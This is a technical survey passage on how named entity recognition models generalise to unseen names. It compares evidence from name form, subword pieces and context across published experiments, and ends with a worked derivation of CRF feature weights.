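The words inside a name can help even if they have never been part of a name before. *Multi-level Representations for Fine-Grained Typing of Knowledge Base Entities* (2017) gives the example of *Aunt Mary's Nectarine Compote*. A model can learn good embeddings for *nectarine* and *compote* from ordinary sentences about food, and their sum is enough to type the whole name as food. The same article notes that all evidence of this kind is limited, since a person's name doesn't reveal whether the person is a politician or an athlete.

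### Subword pieces

Recent models mostly work with pieces of words. *BPEmb* (Heinzerling and Strube, 2017) provides embeddings for such pieces in 275 languages. It forms the pieces by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit. A rare word stays split into several pieces, each with its own embedding. The ending *-shire* in *Melfordshire* suggests a place, and *-osis* in *Myxomatosis* suggests a disease.

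Heinzerling and Strube trained models to choose among 89 entity types from the name alone. Their best English model had an average precision of about 65%. The algorithm that splits names into pieces chooses the pieces by frequency, so some carry no useful meaning. Even after 100,000 merges, it split the Japanese place name *Toyoda* into *toy* and *oda*. A meaningful piece can also suggest the wrong type. In "Radiohead played Myxomatosis", only the context shows that "Myxomatosis" is a song.

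### A disease name with an unusual form

All of these routes depend on name regularity, the degree to which names of one type share a recognisable form. Many disease names end in *disease* or *syndrome*, but *COVID-19* does not resemble them. *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?* (Kim and Kang, 2021) uses *COVID-19* to test what happens when a new name has an irregular form.

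Kim and Kang trained BioBERT, a version of BERT adapted to biomedical text, on the NCBI-disease corpus of disease names. In the corpus's test set, it found 84.1% of the mentions whose name and concept were both new. In 5,000 sentences about COVID-19, it found only 45.7% of the occurrences of *COVID-19*. When they shortened the name to *COVID* in the same sentences, recall rose to 85.8%. Neither string was in the training data and the contexts were identical, so the difference must come from the form of the name.

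The model's 45.7% recall on *COVID-19* came largely from one training name, *EA-2*. Changing that name to *EA* and retraining the model reduced recall to 11.2%. A second corpus, BC5CDR, has no disease names of this form, though it has chemicals such as *MK-486*. A model trained on its disease names found only 3.4% of the occurrences of *COVID-19*. Replacing one disease abbreviation in the training data with an invented one such as *IST-5* raised this to 14.8%, and replacing ten raised it to 27.6%. The models missed the name even where the context was clear, as in "treatment of COVID-19 patients with hypoxia".

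Kim and Kang also collected eight rare diseases whose names the model had missed in plain descriptions of the diseases. Recall in other texts ranged from 1.0% for *47, XXY* to 71.1% for *precocious puberty*. Because they picked diseases the model had already missed, these figures are weak evidence of how common such failures are.

### Replacing names with random strings

Kim and Kang changed the form of one name. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, removed name regularity from a whole corpus. They replaced the mentions in ACE 2005 with random strings of words, in both the training and test data, and retrained a tagger that combines BERT with a CRF. They did this in two ways:

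- **Consistent strings.** Every occurrence of a name gets the same replacement, so *Putin* might become *the united* throughout. The form of the name no longer indicates its type, but the model can still memorise the string. Lin and colleagues call this name permutation.
- **One-off strings.** Every occurrence gets its own replacement, so one *Putin* might become *the united* and another *which girl*. Almost no test string occurs in training, and the model has only the context to go on. They call this mention permutation.

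They chose ACE because it annotates pronouns and descriptions such as *the president* as well as names. In a corpus that annotates only names, a random string could stand for either a name or a description, so it would be unclear whether the model should label it. The results therefore cover more kinds of mention than names. They also used a version of BERT that ignores capitals, so the test leaves out one of the strongest clues to a name in English.

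| F1 by type | Original data | Consistent strings | One-off strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 86.3 | 73.4 | 61.8 |
| Organisation | 76.5 | 44.3 | 39.4 |
| Geo-political entity | 80.9 | 49.7 | 33.3 |
| Facility | 69.2 | 38.0 | 32.2 |
| Location | 40.6 | 28.2 | 18.6 |
| Weapon | 74.7 | 33.3 | 9.4 |
| Vehicle | 62.0 | 23.9 | 21.9 |
| **All** | **81.8** | **62.3** | **51.6** |

Consistent strings cut F1 by about a quarter overall and by far more for most types. The damage was much greater for mentions absent from the training data:

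| Data | Precision, seen | Precision, unseen | Recall, seen | Recall, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.4 | 73.0 | 89.1 | 79.1 |
| Consistent strings | 82.5 | 38.3 | 76.3 | 46.7 |
| One-off strings | – | 49.4 | – | 54.0 |

On the original data, recall is 10 points lower for unseen mentions than for seen ones. When each name is consistently replaced with the same random string, the gap is 30 points. The model can still memorise *the united* as a person and recognise it later, but a new random string has nothing in common with the old ones. Lin and colleagues conclude that name regularity is critical for generalising to unseen mentions.

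### Do repeated names discourage learning from context?

One-off strings (last column of the table) give the model less information than consistent ones, so its overall F1 is lower. Surprisingly, it does better on unseen mentions, with recall of 54.0 against 46.7 and precision of 49.4 against 38.3. Recall is higher for each of the four types that Lin and colleagues report separately, and for organisations it rises from 27.8 to 38.9.

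Lin and colleagues explain this by what the model has to learn during training. In the original ACE data, 58% of test mentions also occur in the training set, and consistent replacement preserves this repetition. A network can then get most training examples right by memorising frequent strings, without learning which contexts surround a person or a facility. With one-off strings, only context helps. They conclude that high mention coverage weakens a model's ability to generalise.

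The two recall figures cover different mentions, which weakens the comparison. With consistent strings, "unseen" covers the roughly 42% of test mentions that were already absent from training. With one-off strings, nearly every test mention is unseen, including pronouns and names that were frequent in the original data. The published figures confirm this, since a precision of 49.4 and a recall of 54.0 give an F1 of 51.6, which is the model's score on the whole test set. If frequent mentions tend to occur in more revealing contexts, recall with one-off strings would be higher for that reason alone. Scoring both models on the same mentions would show whether this explains the difference, but Lin and colleagues do not report such a test.

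### How much context and how many names a model needs

Lin and colleagues also reduced the variety of the training data, keeping between 5% and 100% of it. In context reduction, they kept only some of the sentences, duplicated them, and filled them with names of the right type from the full training set. The data still contained every name, but in fewer contexts. In mention reduction, they kept every sentence but drew the names from a small pool. For comparison, they only removed sentences, which reduces the variety of both names and contexts.

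With context reduction, scores for persons, organisations and geo-political entities did not improve noticeably after the model had about 30% of the sentences. Scores for facilities, which have far fewer examples, kept improving. With mention reduction, and when Lin and colleagues simply removed sentences, scores kept rising as the model got more data. They infer that a pretrained model needs only a moderate number of sentences to learn the useful contexts, and that further annotation mostly teaches it more about names. They suggest learning names and contexts separately, with names coming from cheaper sources such as gazetteers.

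But the score may also have plateaued because the model relies mostly on names. Such a model would gain little from extra contexts, whether or not it had learned the contexts well. The experiment shows that more contexts stopped raising the score, but not that the model had learned all it could from them.

### The objection to random strings

Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, object that replacing names with random strings makes the entity type impossible to determine in some sentences. In "James won the league", only the name shows that the winner is a person and not a team. If a random string replaces *James*, even a perfect reader cannot recover the type, but the model is still penalised for failing to do so. They add that strings such as *which girl* produce sentences unlike anything in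 BERT's pretraining data. Random strings may also make it harder to find where a mention begins and ends.

Lin and colleagues accept that some of their sentences became ambiguous, but reply that real text has the same problem, as in a tweet that says only that *La La Land* is great. That is a fair defence of the test as a model of hard cases, but it doesn't answer the objection about what the scores measure. The fall from 81.8 to 51.6 reflects unanswerable sentences and unnatural text as well as the loss of useful names. It cannot show that a model ignored usable context, because often there was none.

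A weaker version of the conclusion about name regularity still holds. Unnatural text affects seen and unseen strings alike, yet recall fell by 13 points on seen mentions and by 32 on unseen ones. Unanswerable sentences may account for part of that difference, since memorising a string helps even when the context does not, but this confirms that context often cannot replace the evidence in a name. Kim and Kang's experiment supports the same conclusion and largely avoids the objection, because *COVID* fits naturally into sentences about *COVID-19*.

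The claim that repeated names discourage learning from context is less secure. Ghaddar and colleagues' objection applies to both kinds of random string, so it gives no particular reason to reject the comparison. The bigger problem is that the comparison uses different mentions, so the claim is plausible but unproven. Most of the objection does not apply to the reduction tests, because they use real names of the right type, but how to interpret those tests remains open.

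### Streets and films

Outside such experiments, some types of name are more regular than others. A model that has learned *Cherry Street* and *8th Avenue* can recognise most other streets from their last word, and many personal names combine a familiar first name with a surname. Film titles, however, can be almost any string of words. *Gone with the Wind*, for example, is not a noun phrase. In *Locating Complex Named Entities in Web Text* (2007), Downey, Broadhead and Etzioni singled out film and book titles as hard to locate in text. They looked for sequences of words that occur together unusually often on the web, a clue that doesn't depend on the title's form.

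Lin and colleagues tested four irregular types on Wikipedia sentences, using links to films, television series, songs and books as annotations. They trained on 5,000 sentences and tested on 10,000. In the test set, 27% of the mentions also occurred in training, less than half the share in ACE.

| Type | Precision, seen | Precision, unseen | Recall, seen | Recall, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 80.7 | 71.5 | 88.4 | 71.4 |
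| Television series | 91.5 | 65.8 | 88.0 | 74.7 |
| Song | 77.9 | 56.4 | 68.8 | 62.5 |
| Book | 83.7 | 54.0 | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| **All** | **87.4** | **66.6** | **86.3** | **71.1** |

On unseen titles, the model's precision fell by 21 points and its recall by 15, compared with 10 points each on the original ACE data. The two corpora differ in many other ways, so name regularity need not explain the whole difference. Still, these drops are much smaller than those with random strings in ACE. Lin and colleagues point out that titles keep some regularity, such as initial capitals, and that Wikipedia often introduces them with a phrase like *in the film*. They used a version of BERT that distinguishes capitals here because they had found that capitals could matter a great deal for these types. Every sentence contained at least one title, so precision would probably be lower on ordinary text, where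 there are more opportunities for false positives.

They also varied the number of training sentences from 500 to 10,000, and F1 improved little beyond 3,000. They took this as further evidence that a model needs only a moderate number of contexts, assuming that it learns little from irregular titles about other titles.

Newer models have reduced the dependence on annotated names without removing it. In *Padārtha*, the 2026 Sanskrit benchmark, a CRF and the fine-tuned models had the largest gaps in recall between seen and unseen names. Google's Gemini kept much more of its recall on unseen names, finding between 55.6% and 67.2% of them. Sanskrit has no capital letters, so no model could use them to find a name. However, Gemini's higher recall could reflect exposure to the names during pretraining as well as better use of their form.

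## How context helps with unseen entities

The title *Gone with the Wind* does not look like a name, and an invented village such as *Tavrin* shares no word with any name in the training data. To label them, a system needs evidence from the surrounding words. The best evidence is a context that fixes the entity type whatever the name is, such as "The flight to X leaves in two hours". Other contexts leave the type open or only narrow the choice. In "X announced a cut in spending", X could be a company, a country or a minister, but is unlikely to be a river.

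Context may not help, either because the sentence does not constrain the entity's type or because the model fails to use a constraint that is present. To study both problems, Agarwal and colleagues built some taggers that use only the word and others that use only its context, and then gave people the same task.

### Taggers that see only the word or only its context

Their main model is a BiLSTM-CRF, which combines a CRF with two recurrent networks, one for each reading direction. The full system labels each word using both networks' running summaries of the text up to and including that word.

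For the context-only version, Agarwal and colleagues took each network's summary one step earlier, before it had read the word being tagged. To tag *Tavrin* in "The flight to Tavrin leaves in two hours", the tagger uses one summary of *The flight to* and another of *leaves in two hours*, which the second network reads backwards. The researchers also tested the left and right contexts separately.

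One kind of word-only system is a lookup table, which works like the memorisation baseline but on single words. The other is a logistic regression classifier that labels each word from its GloVe embedding, so it can also label unseen words that resemble those in the training data.

The word-only version of BERT was trained on single words. The context-only version is the ordinary fine-tuned model, tested with one word at a time replaced by a placeholder. The placeholder did not appear in its training, which may lower its scores.

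The table shows F1, counted word by word. The systems were trained on CoNLL-2003 for the first two columns, and trained and tested on MUC-6, an older news corpus, for the third.

| System | CoNLL-2003 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 67.7 | 39.8 | 65.2 |
| GloVe classifier, word only | 77.2 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| BiLSTM-CRF, left context only | 50.8 | 28.4 | 64.7 |
| BiLSTM-CRF, right context only | 56.6 | 29.6 | 59.2 |
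| BiLSTM-CRF, context on both sides | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
| **BiLSTM-CRF, full** | **91.0** | **63.6** | **90.9** |
| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT, context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |
| **BERT, full** | **92.5** | **75.2** | **96.7** |

With context alone, the BiLSTM-CRF does worse than a lookup table on all three corpora. Its precision on CoNLL-2003 is only 70.1, against 84.1 for the lookup table, so context often leads it to a wrong label. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a better system would have to recognise more constraining contexts and also judge when to rely on the word instead of the context. Which side of the context is more useful differs between the corpora, partly because of patterns peculiar to each, such as sports results in CoNLL-2003.

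These scores reflect both the text around a name and, in longer names, the name's other words, because the taggers hide only one word at a time. When *Institute* is hidden in *Yangon Institute of Technology*, the context still includes *Yangon* and *of Technology*.

The Wikipedia results give some indication of how context helps with unseen names, which the study does not score separately. The CoNLL-2003 training data contains 65% of the name words in its own test set but only 42% of those in the Wikipedia text. On the less familiar Wikipedia text, the lead of word-only BERT over context-only BERT shrinks from 29 points to 6, but the context-only BiLSTM-CRF loses half its score. The BiLSTM-CRF learned about contexts only from Reuters stories, whereas BERT had also learned from a large body of general text.

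### Finding a name and choosing its type

Agarwal and colleagues also report how often each system recognised a word as part of a name, whatever type it chose. Combining the two sets of scores separates how well a system finds names from how well it classifies them.

| System and test data | Name words recognised | Recognised and correctly typed | Correct type, if recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF, context only, CoNLL-2003 | 58.0% | 52.1% | 90% |
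| GloVe classifier, word only, CoNLL-2003 | 86.9% | 74.3% | 86% |
| BiLSTM-CRF, context only, Wikipedia | 27.1% | 21.4% | 79% |
| GloVe classifier, word only, Wikipedia | 74.8% | 48.9% | 65% |

The context-only tagger misses many names, but it classifies the ones it finds at least as accurately as the word-only classifier does. Its main weakness is detecting names, because hiding a word also hides its capital letter. Without the capital, "They waited in X" could end with *Leeds* or *silence*. In ordinary use, even an unfamiliar name keeps its capital, so a tagger can use the capital to detect the name and the context to determine its type.

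The last column overstates the context-only tagger's accuracy, because the names the tagger finds are probably those in the most revealing contexts. Its accuracy would probably be lower if it had to choose a type for every name.

### A tagger with gates

Single-evidence taggers don't show how a model weighs the two kinds of evidence when it has both. Agarwal and colleagues therefore built a version of the BiLSTM-CRF that keeps them in separate vectors, *x<sup>w</sup>* for the word and *x<sup>c</sup>* for its context, and multiplies each by a number called a gate:

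$$g_w = \sigma(W^{gw}[x^w; x^c]), \qquad g_c = \sigma(W^{gc}[x^w; x^c])$$

$$x^{wc} = g_w x^w + g_c x^c$$

The square brackets join the two vectors end to end, *W<sup>gw</sup>* and *W<sup>gc</sup>* are learned weights, and the function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 shuts its evidence out, and a gate near 1 lets it through. The network computes both gates afresh for each word and labels the word from the combined vector *x<sup>wc</sup>*. On CoNLL-2003, the average values were:

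| Words | Context gate | Word gate |
|---|---|---|
| In a name, labelled correctly | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| In a name, labelled wrongly | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Not in a name, labelled correctly | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Not in a name, labelled wrongly | 0.90 | 0.61 |

For words in names, the context gate is the same whether the label is right or wrong, but the word gate is much lower when the label is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the model relies too much on word identity.

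The gates are weak evidence for that. A vector's influence depends on its gate, its length and the weights of later layers, so a context gate of 0.91 and a word gate of 0.83 do not mean that context counts for more. Comparing the same gate across different words is safer, but it shows only a correlation, since an unfamiliar word could cause both the low word gate and the error. In that case discounting the word was correct and the model failed because the context was not enough, which is close to the opposite of relying too much on the word.

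The context gate may not measure how useful the context is either, because it may open whenever the model takes a word for a name. It averages about 0.9 for names and for ordinary words that the model mistakes for names, but 0.61 for ordinary words that it labels correctly. Setting the gates by hand and checking which labels change would be a better test of what the model depends on. The averages do show that the model tends to make errors when little evidence from the word gets through, and that it does not let in more context to compensate.

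BERT has many attention values for every piece of every word, rather than a comparable pair of numbers. When Agarwal and colleagues took the maximum or mean of these values, the results for word and context were similar.

### What people can infer from the context

Agarwal and colleagues showed three annotators a sentence from CoNLL-2003 with one word blanked out. The annotators had to say whether the missing word belonged to a person, an organisation, a location, a miscellaneous name or no name. They could choose several answers, and the study used the answer with the most votes.

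On 20 words that the context-only BiLSTM-CRF had labelled correctly, the annotators were right about 17. On 200 words that it had labelled wrongly, they did far worse:

| Annotators' answer | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 23.5% |
| Wrong | 111 | 55.5% |
| No majority | 42 | 21% |

When the tagger fails, people often cannot identify the entity type from the context either. They correctly chose an organisation where a government was "anxious about ___'s debts", and the missing word was the name of a metals producer. But they chose a person for "the granddaughter of ___'s Fascist dictator Benito Mussolini", where the missing word was *Italy*. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a model that used context as people do would perform only slightly better.

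The 23.5% figure probably understates what a careful reader could do. The Mussolini sentence does point to a country. In another sentence the blank is between "former interior minister" and a surname, yet two of the three annotators chose an organisation. Some of the 200 words are not in names (one is *and*, another *October*), and the tagger had failed on all 200, so the figure does not estimate how often context reveals the type of an unseen name.

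When the word was hidden, BERT was right about 66% of the words the annotators got right and 49% of those they did not. Some sentences evidently contain clues that people miss. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that BERT had seen similar contexts in the training data.

They also showed people the same 200 words without their sentences. People labelled 132 of them correctly, and the GloVe classifier 146. This comparison unfairly favours words over context, because the sample consists of cases in which the tagger had already failed to find the right label from context.

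### What a perfect choice between systems would gain

To estimate how much models could improve their use of the evidence, Agarwal and colleagues scored an oracle, which picks a system that gave the correct answer if there is one. Each cell below gives the F1 of the ordinary system named in the second column, followed by the oracle's.

| The oracle chooses between | Ordinary system | CoNLL-2003 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
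|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-context and right-context taggers | BiLSTM-CRF with both sides | 59.8 / 75.3 | 30.2 / 49.3 | 61.1 / 85.3 |
| Full BiLSTM-CRF, left-context, right-context and word-based taggers | Full BiLSTM-CRF | 91.0 / 95.1 | 63.6 / 76.8 | 90.9 / 96.1 |
| All three versions of BERT | Full BERT | 92.5 / 96.5 | 75.2 / 90.1 | 96.7 / 98.5 |
| Context-only BiLSTM-CRF and context-only BERT | Better of the two | 59.8 / 83.7 | 52.2 / 79.0 | 73.5 / 84.6 |

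The two full systems gain most on Wikipedia, where fewer of the names are familiar. Some of BERT's gain comes from words it labels correctly when they are hidden but wrongly when they are visible. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that BERT's attention to the word itself keeps it from using helpful context.

Oracle scores are upper limits, though, and they always show some gain when systems make different mistakes. If two systems were right 60% and 52% of the time and their errors were unrelated, at least one would be right 81% of the time. That is close to the 83.7 in the last row, although F1 is not quite the same as accuracy. A real system has to choose which evidence to use without access to the correct answer, and the experiment doesn't show how to do that.

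### Context from pretraining and context from annotated text

A tagger can learn about contexts from annotated sentences, as the BiLSTM-CRF does, or from the much larger body of plain text used to pretrain a language model. Taillé and colleagues measured the two separately with ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo first builds a vector for each word from its letters, then adjusts it to the sentence using networks that read in both directions. The unadjusted vector, which they call ELMo[0], serves as a version without context.

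They fed each version into two taggers: a BiLSTM-CRF, which learns about contexts during NER training, and a tagger that replaces the BiLSTM with a simple layer that treats each word separately, though its CRF still links neighbouring labels. They trained all four combinations on CoNLL-2003. The table gives each combination's F1 on new mentions, which share no word with any training mention of the same type.

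| Source of context | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes | WNUT 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.6 | 56.8 | 32.4 |
| NER training only | 83.5 | 66.1 | 32.6 |
| Pretraining only | 80.1 | 69.5 | 37.5 |
| Both | 85.8 | 72.4 | 36.5 |

Context learned from NER training helps more than pretrained context when the test text is also Reuters news. Pretrained context helps more on OntoNotes, where the text is more varied, and on social media NER training adds almost nothing. The BiLSTM was trained on one small news corpus, so it has learned only a narrow range of contexts. Within OntoNotes, adding pretrained context to a BiLSTM-CRF raises overall F1 by only 0.6 points on broadcast news, but by almost 5 on magazines, telephone calls and web text.

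Taillé and colleagues say that on WNUT 2017, NER-trained context harms a tagger that already has pretrained context. Adding it lowers ELMo's score on new mentions by one point, which is within the usual variation between training runs, and BERT's by 1.5. These results are stronger evidence that NER-trained context doesn't help such taggers on this dataset than that it harms them.

Context helps more with new names than with familiar ones. With a BiLSTM-CRF on OntoNotes, pretrained context raises F1 from 66.1 to 72.4 on new mentions but only from 93.6 to 94.3 on exact matches. Part of the difference is that familiar names leave less room for improvement. But the gain is still larger for new mentions when measured as a share of the distance to a perfect score, at about 19% compared with 11% for exact matches.

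Part of ELMo's advantage comes from representing words better, not from context. On the same new mentions in OntoNotes, ELMo[0], which uses no pretrained context, scores 66.1, compared with 60.4 for an older combination of GloVe and vectors learned from letters. On WNUT 2017, the better word representations add 13 points, and context adds only 4 more. Better results on unseen names therefore don't prove that a newer model uses context better.

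The two studies are compatible. Agarwal and colleagues found that context alone is a poor basis for labelling whole texts, which are full of familiar names and ordinary words. Taillé and colleagues found that context helps most when the name itself provides the least information. *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models* (2020) adds that accuracy also depends on whether the context, as well as the name, has occurred in training. An unseen name is therefore harder to label when the kind of sentence is also unfamiliar.

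### Measuring the information in names and contexts

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust NER Datasets*, measured how much a name and its context each reveal about the name's type. They trained one BERT classifier on names without sentences and another on sentences with the whole name masked. Both classifiers were given the name's position and only had to predict its type, so the test doesn't measure how hard it is to find names.

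Their measure is the number of bits by which the evidence raises the probability of the correct type *y*:

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 p(y \mid x) - \log_2 p(y)$$

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability a classifier gives the correct type after seeing the evidence *x*, and *p*(*y*) is the probability from a model that sees no evidence. One bit means that the evidence doubles the probability. A negative value means that the evidence is misleading. Their examples include both kinds:

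| Sentence | Missing name | Bits from context | Bits from name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "___ is playing a trick on us he says" | *America* | −5.25 | 1.78 |
| "China and ___ have become important mutual trade partners" | *Russia* | 1.82 | 1.85 |
| "On Tuesday; ___ directors announced plans to spin off two big divisions" | *Trelleborg's* | 2.19 | −0.12 |

Whoever plays a trick is usually a person, so the first context makes the correct type about 38 times less probable. The name in the last sentence is little help, but only an organisation is likely to have directors and divisions.

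On average, the name was more informative than the context in all six datasets that Ma and colleagues examined, including CoNLL-2003, OntoNotes and WNUT 2017. For most individual mentions, though, the two were nearly equal. In CoNLL-2003, they differed by less than half a bit for 78% of mentions. The context was clearly more informative for 8% of mentions in CoNLL-2003 and 26% in WNUT 2017, which has unusual names.

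For most names in CoNLL-2003, a model could use either the name or its context, and training does little to make it learn both. Ma and colleagues tested this by adding 1,000 examples to a training set of 1,000 and measuring F1 on names outside the training vocabulary. In CoNLL-2003, adding examples whose name and context were equally informative barely changed the score, from 64.3 to 64.1. Adding examples whose context was more informative than the name raised it to 68.0. In ACE 2005, the score rose from 73.9 to 74.5 with the first kind of example and to 76.6 with the second.

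The result supports the idea that models learn less from context when names are easy. It also avoids a weakness in the random-string comparison by Lin and colleagues, because every model is evaluated on the same test set. But examples with uninformative names also tend to contain rarer names, so some of the improvement could come from training on a wider variety of names.

A model that has learned mostly from names does badly when only the context is reliable. When Ghaddar and colleagues swapped names between entity types in the CoNLL-2003 test set, a large BERT model scored just 25.5.

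*Padārtha* repeats the measurement on Sanskrit epic verse, with a test set chosen to include many rare names. About half of its mentions do not occur in the training data. The result is the reverse of that of Ma and colleagues:

| Entity types | Bits from name | Bits from context |
|---|---|---|
| 5 broad types | −0.18 | +0.41 |
| 18 detailed types | −0.31 | +1.19 |

Given only the name, the classifier does worse than it would by relying on how common each type was in training. Context helps most with the detailed types, for example in telling a god from a sage. The languages, genres and types all differ from those of the earlier study, so the rarity of the names may not be the only cause.

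A tagger can miss a name even when the context is useful. The classifiers in *Padārtha* use MuRIL, a BERT-like model for Indian languages. When used as an ordinary tagger on the broad types, MuRIL finds 81% of seen names and 24% of unseen ones. Three-quarters of its errors are names it misses altogether, and only 8% are names it locates correctly but assigns the wrong type. The context-only BiLSTM-CRF showed a similar imbalance on English.

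### Context and newer language models

Most text-generating language models read from left to right, so the vector for a word contains nothing about the words after it. This is a limitation when a developer labels words from their vectors, as is done with BERT. In "Tavrin has appointed a new chief executive", the vector for *Tavrin* cannot reflect the appointment. *Just Pass Twice* (2026) reports that such models often miss a name near the start of a sentence, or give it the wrong type, when the deciding evidence comes later. Its remedy is to enter the sentence twice, so that the vector for each word in the second copy can reflect the whole sentence. A model that writes out its answer after reading the sentence is less restricted, because it can use the whole sentence.

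Given enough context, current models can often identify an entity without its name. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on a related task, matching records of historical people and places from the Mongol world across languages. With the names removed, accuracy was between 81% and 94%. Restoring the names raised accuracy by 6 to 19 percentage points for four models and lowered it slightly for the fifth, a drop that was not statistically significant. The historical evidence in these records identifies a particular entity, so the results are weak evidence about whether a single sentence can reveal an entity's type.

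Short texts that leave an entity's type open remain difficult. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 rare personal names that differ by one letter from the name of something else. They put these names into two-sentence texts, after checking that each text would suit either a person or the other kind of entity. One text reports "traces of Adomite" at a work site. Adomite is a real surname, but it resembles *adamite*, the name of a mineral.

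Twelve language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised between 59% and 87% of the rare names as people. Eleven of the twelve recognised more than 96% of common first names in the same kind of text. In a survey that used some of the names that models often got wrong, respondents identified 66% of the rare names and 97% of the common ones.

Pham and colleagues count any answer other than "person" as an error, which makes sense for software that has to remove personal names from documents. It is less fair as a test of reading context, because they chose texts that do not determine the entity type. A reader of the Adomite sentence, for example, would need to know already that Adomite is a surname.

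## How a feature pushes a model toward the wrong type

Unlike the Adomite sentence, many sentences contain enough evidence to determine a name's type, but a model still predicts the wrong one because it gives some features too much weight and others too little. A feature is misleading when its learned weight favours the wrong type for a given mention. Because of how training sets the weights, misleading features cause more errors on unseen names than on seen ones.

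### How training sets a weight

Training a CRF raises the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotated labels, summed over all training sentences. Most systems subtract a penalty for large weights. *A Logic-based Approach to Generatively Defined Discriminative Modeling* (2014) gives the usual form, here for *N* sentences:

$$\ell(w) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(Y^{(j)} \mid X^{(j)}) - \frac{\mu}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^2$$

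The constant μ sets the strength of the penalty. To find out which way to move a single weight, the training algorithm computes the slope of this quantity:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_k} = \sum_{j} F_k(X^{(j)}, Y^{(j)}) - \sum_{j} \sum_{Y} p(Y \mid X^{(j)})\, F_k(X^{(j)}, Y) - \mu w_k$$

The first sum is the observed count, the number of times the feature is active under the annotated labels. The second is the expected count, the average number of times it is active under the current model's label probabilities. If the observed count is higher, the weight goes up. *Training Conditional Random Fields with Natural Gradient Descent* (2015) notes that without the penalty, the two counts are equal at the best fit.

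Suppose the words "flight to" come before a location 100 times in the training data, and never before anything else. If the model gives each of these locations a probability of 0.6, the expected count is 60, and the difference of 40 between the observed and expected counts raises the weight of "flight to". If the probability is 0.98, the difference is only 2.

It makes no difference which features raised the probability to 0.98. If all 100 mentions are of *London* and *Paris*, the features for those two names may be enough to make the location label nearly certain. The expected count for "flight to" is then close to 100 even if its weight is close to zero, so training hardly changes that weight. "Flight to" would be strong evidence that an unseen name is a location, but the model can label every training mention without it.

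### An unseen town and a misleading word

In an invented and much simplified example, a model has to decide whether *Torvik* is a location or a person in "The flight to Torvik, said Hansen, was late". In its training data, "flight to" occurs equally often with *n* different place names, and those names occur nowhere else. To fit the labels, the feature weights in each of these sentences must add up to 4 toward location.

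Let *c* be the weight of "flight to" and *a* the weight of each name, so that *c* + *a* = 4. Many pairs of values satisfy this condition, including *c* = 0 with *a* = 4. The penalty selects the pair with the smallest sum of squares, *c*² + *na*², in which *c* appears once because all the names share it. The minimum is at

$$c = \frac{4n}{n+1}, \qquad a = \frac{4}{n+1}$$

The slope gives the same answer. "Flight to" is active in *n* times as many sentences as any single name, so the gap between its observed and expected counts is *n* times as large, and so is its weight at the optimum.

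The misleading word is *said*. Agarwal and colleagues give "X said" as an example of a pattern that restricts X to a person, and in news training data the speaker's name is usually next to that verb. Suppose the feature "*said* shortly after the name" has a weight of 2.5 toward person. In this sentence the speaker is Hansen, but the feature is also active for *Torvik*. The score for location is the weight toward location minus the weight toward person, and a score *s* gives location a probability of 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>).

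| Names sharing "flight to" | Weight of "flight to" | Weight of each name | Seen name: score (probability) | *Torvik*: score (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 (0.82) | −0.5 (0.38) |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 (0.82) | 0.5 (0.62) |
| 9 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 (0.82) | 1.1 (0.75) |

A seen place name keeps the correct label however many names (*n*) shared the context in training, because the name and the context together outweigh *said*. *Torvik* is unseen, so only the context counters *said*. If "flight to" occurred with just one name in training, *said* outweighs the context and the model labels the town a person. With more names, the context carries more weight and the label is correct, though less certain than for a seen name. If the weight of *said* toward person rose to 3.5, a seen name would still be labelled a location, but *Torvik* would be only if at least eight names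 had shared the context.

The weight on "flight to" depends on how many different names follow it, so a thousand sentences about flights to London would still leave it with only half the total weight. This is a possible mechanism for Lin and colleagues' claim that repeated names discourage learning from context, a claim their own comparison did not prove.

Real text is harder than the example in one way, because place names also occur in sentences that give no clue to their type, such as "Everyone was talking about X". In those sentences, the name alone must supply the weight of 4. If this is true of every name that follows "flight to", the sum of squares is smallest when "flight to" has zero weight. *Torvik* then scores −2.5, and its probability of being a location is 0.08. But real models have an advantage over the example, because they have features for spelling or embeddings that an unseen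 name can share with seen ones.

The argument also implies that some entity types are more likely to be misclassified than others. In CoNLL-2003, most locations in the test data also occur in training, but few persons do. Contexts typical of people therefore probably occur with many different names, while contexts typical of places occur with the same few. If so, the simplified model predicts that person contexts get more weight and that unseen places are mistaken for people more often than the reverse, though this is not a measured result.

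### Where misleading features come from

Some features mislead because of chance patterns in the training sample. Suppose half the names in a small training set refer to people, and a word unrelated to entity type appears beside three names. All three will refer to people one time in eight, so among 1,000 such words, about 125 would look like perfect evidence for a person. The penalty limits how far these words can mislead the model, because a word that occurs three times can have an observed count at most three above its expected count. More annotated text removes most of these correlations.

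More text from the same source does not help when the pattern is a real property of that source. Agarwal and colleagues counted two such patterns: sports scores such as "France 0 Italy 1", where the numbers are a sign that the names are teams, and honorifics such as *Mr.* before a person's name.

| Text | Organisations in sports scores | Persons after an honorific |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, training | 25.9% | 2.7% |
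| CoNLL-2003, Test A | 22.1% | 2.2% |
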